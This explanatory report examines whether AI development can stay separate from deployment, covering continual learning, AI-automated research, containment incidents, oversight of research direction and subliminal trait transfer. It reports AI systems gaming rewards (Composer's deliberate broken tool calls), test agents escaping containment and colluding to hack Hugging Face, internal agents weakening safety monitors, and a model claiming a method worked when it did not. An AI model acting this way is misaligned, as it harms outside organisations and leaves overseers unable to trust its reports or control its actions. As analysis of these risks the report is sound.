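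Unlike the players in the game, real developers do not press a single button, and many "self-improvement" projects will fail. Conitzer sets the value of a rival's success at zero, but a company or government that feared a rival's power would count it as a loss and would have more reason to start. Developers also disagree about *r*. If one of them puts it at 1/4, it will start whatever the others do. In the flammable house, a more cautious rival that expects this does better by starting too, even if it still puts *r* at 3/2. Cautious developers would therefore have to include the optimistic ones in any agreement or persuade them that the risk is higher, which is difficult when, as Conitzer believes, nobody yet understands the risk well enough to measure it.

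## Do deployed systems stay fixed?

Most AI products in 2026 still run on weights that stay the same until the developer releases a new version. But many change during use because they store notes, and at least one company now replaces a model's weights several times a day. These changes do not automatically breach the principle. Drexler, who favours central learning from users' experience, lists "in-use feedback, and upgrades" among the tasks of development. The first condition fails only when users receive a change that the developer has not tested and released.

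A translation service, for example, could change in any of these ways:

| What changes | Example | Does the developer test and release each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the next release | The service gets new weights every three months | Yes |
| Memory, notes or tools | The service builds up a glossary of each customer's preferred terms | No, only the software that keeps the glossary |
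| Weights, in frequent releases | The developer retrains the model on corrections every few hours and runs automatic tests | Yes, but the tests have to be short |
| Weights, during use | Each correction alters the weights at once | No |

### Weights that wait for the next release

Users' feedback usually affects a model's weights only through a new release. The news site Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, considers this good for now, because malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed it.

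The drawback of fixed systems is that they repeat the same mistakes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a user's correction may affect only that one incident, so the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a product is fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that companies reveal little about how often they update their models. A customer who gets a worse translation on Tuesday than on Monday usually can't tell whether the model's weights have changed.

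### Memory and notes

A deployed AI product can come to behave differently even though its model's weights stay the same. Assistants such as ChatGPT can remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read files of notes when they start work, and the agent may have written some of those notes itself. An agent can also write a small program for one job and reuse it in the next. A note that a customer likes short answers carries little risk. But an agent that notes that a certain software test always fails and can be ignored may ignore a real fault months later.

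The developer has tested the software that saves and retrieves notes, but not the product with these particular notes in it, so strictly speaking, a growing memory breaches the condition. This is milder than a change in the weights because people can usually read or erase the notes. Developers can also test a product before release with memories that contain mistakes or hostile instructions.

Memory already provides some of the benefit of learning on the job. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* ranks 12 systems on 301 tasks, arranged in six sequences. Each sequence has a hidden regularity, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, that a system can discover early and use later. The top-ranked system received its earlier work as part of its input. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online guide, reports that this system gained 25.4% from experience, the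 most of any. ACE, which was built to manage memory, gained 8.6% and cost the most. The models in the ranking are older than today's best, so current systems may score higher.

A developer that wants its product to learn therefore has a reason to try plain records first, but records don't help with everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that change a model's instructions with methods that change its weights, and found that the best choice depends on what has changed in the world. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for keeping up with changing facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

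### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on its customers' live work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of fragments of text from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours and then repeats.

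When Cursor compared versions on live users, the gains were modest but useful: edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. These measures are close to what the training rewards, so they provide little evidence about abilities it didn't reward.

Composer technically meets the condition for a fixed product, because Cursor tests and releases every version. But deployment has also become a step in training. Cursor said that with Tab, an earlier model that suggests edits as a programmer types, it had to deploy each new version to users to see how the model behaved and get data for the next step. Customers help develop the product as they use it, and any fault the tests miss affects their real work.

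Composer did develop some faults. It often needs to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an incorrect call. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without a correction, this would have sharply reduced how often it made edits. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

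They argue that live training makes such cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't getting done. The argument is good when faults show up quickly. Cursor typically gets feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, but a security hole in the code might not trouble anyone for a year.

### How much testing fits between versions

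Suppose a thorough safety test takes three days. A company that replaces its model every 90 days can test each version before release, and the result describes the product until the next replacement. If the company instead releases a new version every five hours, it will release 14 more while one version is being tested.

The company could wait for each result before releasing the version. A cycle would then take 77 hours instead of five, and in 90 days customers would get 28 versions instead of 432. It could keep training during the tests, but the newest version would then learn from the behaviour of a much older one. Jackson and colleagues say training on outdated behaviour is harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

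A more practical compromise is to run a short test on every version and the long test on one version every three days. A fault that the short test misses could then last for six days if it appeared just after the company had picked a version for the long test. The company could also miss a gradual decline. If each update lowered the score on some ability by a tenth of a percentage point, the company would probably miss the change by comparing each version only with the previous one, but a week of updates would lower the score by more than three points. To catch the decline, the company would have to compare each new version with the last one that passed the long test.

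*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls "loss of certification" the main drawback of continual learning, ahead of computing time. A released model gradually accumulates test results, security reviews and outside approvals, all of which apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing its released file. That would help with record-keeping, but people want certification so that they know how a model behaves, and learning changes that behavior even if the file stays the same.

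### The case for learning from experience

Despite these drawbacks, some prominent researchers think AI systems should learn mainly by acting. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. They think AI has learned a lot from human writing but cannot learn from it what people have not yet discovered.

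Silver and Sutton describe an agent that would keep learning over months or years instead of handling short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. If a user wanted to get fitter, for instance, the agent might learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Silver and Sutton also see a safety advantage. A fixed system may carry on as before when its surroundings change, but one that learns could detect that it was upsetting people and correct itself.

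As with Gwern's case for agents, a developer can accept much of this argument and still release fixed products. Cursor does so by training centrally on its customers' experience. The argument conflicts with the first condition mainly where an agent must adapt to one person over a long time, or to circumstances its developer can't reproduce.

The safety claim also depends on the system learning the right lesson from people's reactions. Silver and Sutton suggest two levels of reward, in which people set a broad goal that determines how the agent combines its measurements. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how this would work, for example which measurement should take priority when two conflict.

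### When the weights change in use

A recent experiment shows what can go wrong when nobody checks what a model learns. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small language models 30 tasks a day and retrained them every night on the attempts that an evaluator had accepted. Each model started work the next morning with its new weights, regardless of how the retraining had changed its behavior. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some a year long. In most of the experiments, the model shopped online for a simulated user.

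Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate, fixed evaluator that judged each attempt by the user's reaction. People often thank an assistant for trying before they give up on it, and one version of the evaluator mistook such polite remarks for approval and accepted the failed attempts as training examples. Three of the five models trained this way collapsed after the first night.

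A better version of the evaluator first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models using it performed nearly as well as models trained on the true results. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 performance had declined to that of models that judged themselves, a drop that a two-week trial would have missed.

In a customer service test, users could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The evaluator read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures that users had thanked the agent for. This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's hope that agents will correct themselves when people are unhappy, because people can be happy with bad work.

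Kongsilp's models had at most 1.7 billion weights and the users were simulated, so larger systems with real customers might do better. However, *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from deployment, cites earlier work in which larger language models forgot more of what they knew when they learned something new. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested whether models could learn just twenty facts, one after another. The models could recite new facts more easily than use them, and later facts interfered with earlier ones. More varied training examples helped. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found that over long training, models also become worse at learning new material.

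Some companies are trying to make deployed models keep learning. The investment firm Radical Ventures writes that Writer, a company it has invested in, sells models that periodically update their weights with what they have recently learned. This meets Drexler's condition only if Writer tests each update before customers use it.

In other research, a model changed its own weights without any training. For *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and its marked answers, and let it run itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model found an internal pattern that separated the maths answers it had finished from those that ran out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller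 models in one family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

Researchers can test an edited model before anyone uses it, so the experiment does not breach the separation principle. But Fan's team hopes for models that keep upgrading themselves for life, with no separation between training and use. Such a model would be very close to the self-modifying agent that Drexler thought people did not need. The method also uses only the kind of computation that already runs models for customers, so a company could not prevent such changes just by keeping training software off its customer-facing computers. It would have to prevent the model from changing its own weights.

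### Rules that limit change

Governments already restrict how some AI products change. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after deployment, from "adaptive" ones, which change as new data comes in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before they are sold, and a significant later change can require another application. This process suits locked software, but it would greatly slow down software that needs frequent improvements.

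In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

The manufacturer of software that looks for cancer in photographs of moles might plan to retrain it twice a year on new photographs. It would specify where the photographs come from, how it will retrain the software, and what a new version must achieve, such as finding 95% of the cancers in a set of images kept out of training. It would also consider whether the software might improve on average but get worse for people with dark skin. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release each version that passes without applying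 again. Some modifications still need a new application, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan for retraining on photographs of moles is very unlikely to cover diagnosing a different disease.

This is close to what Drexler recommends. The manufacturer learns from use, but it has to decide in advance what counts as an acceptable change and test every version against that standard.

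The European Union's AI Act is more permissive towards systems that learn in use. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and need a new one after a substantial modification. But a change to a system that keeps learning after sale does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series supported by Apple and Microsoft among others, adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

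The Act thus lets weights change between releases if the provider has set limits beforehand, whereas Drexler's condition does not let them change. Setting those limits may be hard. Three of Kongsilp's five models with the over-trusting evaluator collapsed, although all five had the same training rules. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, points out that assessment of medical devices traditionally relied on getting the same result under the same conditions. A device that keeps learning may give different results under the same conditions.

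CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider of the risk system improves it under an approved plan. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because the estimates it receives no longer mean quite what they did when its own provider tested it. Testing each system separately would not reveal this problem.

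Neither set of rules does much about general-purpose assistants. CERRE notes that these usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a changed version with. Even for high-risk systems, the European rules are not yet in force. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new starting dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments left the exception for learning systems unchanged.

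### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how much a product gains from more frequent changes to its weights by giving the same work to four versions of one model. The first would have frozen weights and a good memory, the second would be retrained and fully tested by its developer every month, the third would get new weights every five hours after a short test, and the fourth would learn during use. The trial would have to last months, since Kongsilp's best evaluator still looked successful after two weeks. It should also measure abilities and safeguards that the training does not reward, because those can decline without users complaining.

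If the faster learners were only slightly better, developers could keep their products fixed without losing much. A large advantage would pressure developers to give up thorough testing, and the first condition would then probably hold only where customers or regulators insisted on it. To insist on it, they would need to know how often a product's weights change, which tests each version passes and how long those tests take, and most developers do not publish this information.

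## Who does AI research now, and does it stay inside the laboratory?

AI research was easier to isolate from the outside world when its tools could do little besides research. The software that searched for new neural network designs in 2017 could not have broken into another company's computers. By 2026, leading developers were giving much of their research to general-purpose agents capable of doing so. How much a laboratory has to contain depends partly on how much of the research these agents do, and companies have begun to measure that share.

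### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines that went into production software. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

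The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to type more than they used to. Anthropic notes that its software can't trace every line Claude wrote, and that the code not attributed to Claude includes code generated by other programs. People therefore probably type much less than a fifth of the code.

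None of this shows how much faster the research goes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share depends heavily on what counts as code, such as whether to include commands that are used only once, and that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speedup. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

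Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had strongly criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey. It considered the results weak evidence about risk because of the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

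The share of research that AI leads would matter more for the separation principle than the share of code it writes, but Anthropic's essay gives no figure for the share of research. It does describe one project that agents carried out almost entirely by themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant matching the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

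The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

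These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on model-serving tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 30%. If it makes up four tenths, the overall rate is about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. Both of OpenAI's rates rose so much that agents probably did improve, but the figures can't show by how much.

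By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. This measures running time, so an agent that spends all day repeating a failed experiment counts as much as one that finds a better training method. People still had to help with longer tasks, intervening at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over six months.

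OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is consistent with the company's statement that people set its priorities, but it is weak evidence. Choosing between two projects may take one sentence, while the code for either takes thousands of lines, so planning's share of the output would hardly change if agents started making those choices.

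AISI's November primer gives much the same account of the industry, in which agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI likewise maintains that "humans are still central to AI development". Whether they stay central depends partly on how well AI can make the same judgements, which Anthropic has begun to test.

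### Whether research has sped up

The best outside evidence about the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

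The estimate depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

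Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the effects of these causes add together and progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). With METR's lower figure of 1.3, AI alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast.

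The gains at Anthropic look smaller as the measure gets closer to finished research. Engineers merged eight times as much code, researchers thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. The periods and methods differ, but the pattern is what one would expect if experiments must still wait for computing power and people must still review the results. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

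Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said this was to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted evidence. But METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

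The redactions matter because a company's public wording can differ from its private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public statement in August described a large gain in research speed, but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

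### How AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clear case of AI improving the systems that train its successors. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is software that runs and scores every new version. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. The best versions go into a database, and the models draw examples from it for the next round. The code can improve over many rounds while Gemini's weights stay the same.

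Google used AlphaEvolve to improve part of its own training software. Training a neural network involves multiplying very large grids of numbers, which the software first has to cut into blocks that fit on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the operation 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The effect on total training time was small because this operation seems to have taken up only roughly a twentieth of it.

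AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle from one improved version of AlphaEvolve to the next took months. In December 2025, Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers, so the research tool became a product as well.

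This is close to what Drexler recommended. AlphaEvolve produces code that engineers can read, test and reject before anyone uses it. DeepMind preferred the scheduling rule to one from a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it. But the rule now affects jobs throughout Google's data centres. It was harmless during research because AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator and people deployed only the finished one.

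### The same model as researcher and product

A general agent is harder to contain than AlphaEvolve, because it needs access to real computers to be useful. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the affected computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, which it could not have done on an isolated machine. It found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have taken two or three days.

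Customers also use the same models. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company gave selected outside organisations access. The research tool therefore has nearly all the product's abilities, including writing software and operating computers. A developer can no longer assume the tool is harmless on the grounds that it can only design networks.

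### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, models under test at several laboratories entered other organisations' computers. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Meta and Google later confirmed similar incidents with their own models, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

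OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not escaping or carrying out a larger plan.

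Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

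AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the agents in the 10 runs that went wrong had no isolation to break. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

Agents have also interfered with systems inside the laboratory. They compromised OpenAI's research computers in July, and EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If agents can alter these safeguards, people may not notice when something gets out of the laboratory.

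Drexler wrote that research need not affect the world directly, and these incidents do not contradict him. But the lack of direct effects was also his main reason for thinking that basic research could be safe with little human guidance. That reason holds only while containment works, and a laboratory can't know that it is working unless somebody checks.

### Whether better isolation would be enough

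A defender of the principle can reply that the developers in these incidents did not follow it, because they failed to isolate their research from the outside world. On this view, the incidents are a reason to build better barriers, just as a leak from a biological laboratory is a reason to improve the seals, not to abandon sealed laboratories.

This reply is partly right. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were not supposed to reach outside systems, and AISI could have run its test without internet access, though it would have learned less. After July, OpenAI restricted internet access and extended its monitoring. Such changes should prevent many incidents.

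How often research causes harm depends both on how often isolation fails and on how often agents misuse a way out when they have one. In AISI's test, where every run had access, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If a laboratory's isolation failed in one run in 1,000 and agents misused the opening 8% of the time, about one run in 12,000 would cause harm outside. A laboratory that carried out 120,000 runs a year could expect about ten incidents.

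Making isolation ten times more reliable would reduce this to about one incident a year, and so would making agents ten times less likely to misuse access. With both improvements, the laboratory could expect about one incident every ten years. But if automation also led the laboratory to carry out ten times as many runs, it could again expect about one a year.

The 8% is probably too high for ordinary research, because it comes from a cybersecurity challenge with some safety filters switched off. But treating each run as independent makes the example too optimistic, because a single wrong setting can affect every run that uses it. Agents in contact with one another can also act together, as the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face did.

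AISI later found that the agents' behaviour was itself a problem. In October, it reported that it had replayed its scenario with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better behaviour.

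One could also defend Drexler by classifying the incidents as application development. He applied the condition to basic research, and a cybersecurity evaluation of a nearly finished agent is arguably part of application development, for which he wanted close supervision anyway. This is a fair reading of his report, but it is little reassurance now that the agent being evaluated may also write the training code. A laboratory that supervises the agent closely during evaluation but hardly at all when it writes training code is relying on it to behave better with less supervision.

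Isolation also slows research. When OpenAI restored its training service with stricter controls in July, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. Some of that slowdown is temporary, but agents that cannot reach documentation, software libraries or the company's other computers will remain less useful, and their developers will be tempted to grant exceptions.

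So the principle still holds as advice, but the incidents undermine the idea that basic research needs little supervision. Containing general agents takes continuous work by people who understand the research well enough to notice when an agent is doing something other than that research.

### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could measure research automation more reliably by giving agents the same preselected research tasks every few months, so that changes in what people delegate would not affect the result. They could also record who proposed each project and who decided to continue it. METR has recommended that staff surveys use larger samples and more neutral framing, ask for more precise answers, and be supplemented with other evidence that would give earlier warning. OpenAI has renewed its proposal that laboratories publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. METR's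 experience at Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators should also be free to publish more of the underlying evidence.

The number of containment incidents means little without the number of runs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. Eighty escapes would be alarming in 10,000 runs but much less so in 100 million. A useful record would also include failed escape attempts, the access developers had intended, and how long each breach went unnoticed.

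Even a laboratory with no recorded escapes would need many runs to show that escapes are rare. If it sees no escapes in *n* independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 3,000 runs without an escape to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000. The monitoring would have to catch every escape, and the runs would have to resemble ordinary research closely enough that the agents could not tell they were being tested.

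## Can people outside the research loop still steer it?

Good containment keeps research from harming outsiders, but the research may still go in a direction nobody at the laboratory intended. Drexler thought people could stop participating in research and still guide and monitor it. To do that, they would have to set goals that the research follows and judge results they did not produce. By late 2026, researchers had tested several parts of this idea, mostly on small models or short tasks.

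### Who chooses the experiments

AI can already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts when people supply the problem and a way to score answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They tested only experiment design and interpretation. In each of eight tasks, a model received a research problem, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and described the experiments it wanted. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments on a single chip and reported the results. Each run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

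Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

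The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but the quality of their final results has not improved to the same degree.

Models did far worse when they had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique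 did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

The two tests differ mainly in whether they require invention. A model can do well on TasteVal by combining known methods skilfully. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in those or in the experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore cannot show whether people or models are better at inventing things. Epoch's test required an invention and compared it with one that had already succeeded. That is a hard standard, since many human research projects fail too.

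Epoch also tested older models than Opus 5.5, which may explain some of the difference. The difference is probably not due to a shortage of computing power, because Epoch allowed 75 times as many GPU-hours as TasteVal. The AI company Prime Intellect likewise reports that none of its autonomous research runs produced a fundamentally new method. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so such results may soon be out of date.

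In both tests, the models handled random variation badly. The best human experts in TasteVal first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical runs, but to get a lucky score. If chance gives each run's score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

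A manager who approves every experiment therefore adds less than before, at least on well-defined problems, but somebody still has to define the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of their tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had known the rule, but it suggests that models benefit a lot from a clear statement of the goal.

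Models also seem weaker at judging which problems deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between paired AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among researchers. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. The researchers' judgement is also an imperfect standard, because they sometimes disagreed with one another.

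The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. That figure alone doesn't show that people have nearly lost control of the direction, because it counts every decision equally. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 such decisions a month and people make 50 of them. If those 50 determine which projects exist and how the laboratory measures success, people still steer the research. But they may have very little influence if an AI system selects the 50 questions and writes the options.

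### What successors inherit

People who set the goals of research also need the next model to turn out roughly as they intended. Reading the training data that the current model writes for it is an obvious precaution, but may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure for studying subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up entirely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. When they later ask the student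 for its favourite animal, it often says owl, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

The shared base model matters because of how training works. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *d*. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by approximately *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether this is towards the teacher, we can multiply it by *d*:

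*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher overall. This holds even if the input is a list of numbers and *d* includes a fondness for owls. This simplified argument doesn't show how strongly any one trait will transfer, and it fails if the student starts from quite different weights.

Cloud and colleagues accordingly found no transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some when they tested many pairs of small models. They compared each student with control students, which had learned from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed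 a stronger preference than any control. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% beat every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base, but it is usually much weaker without one.

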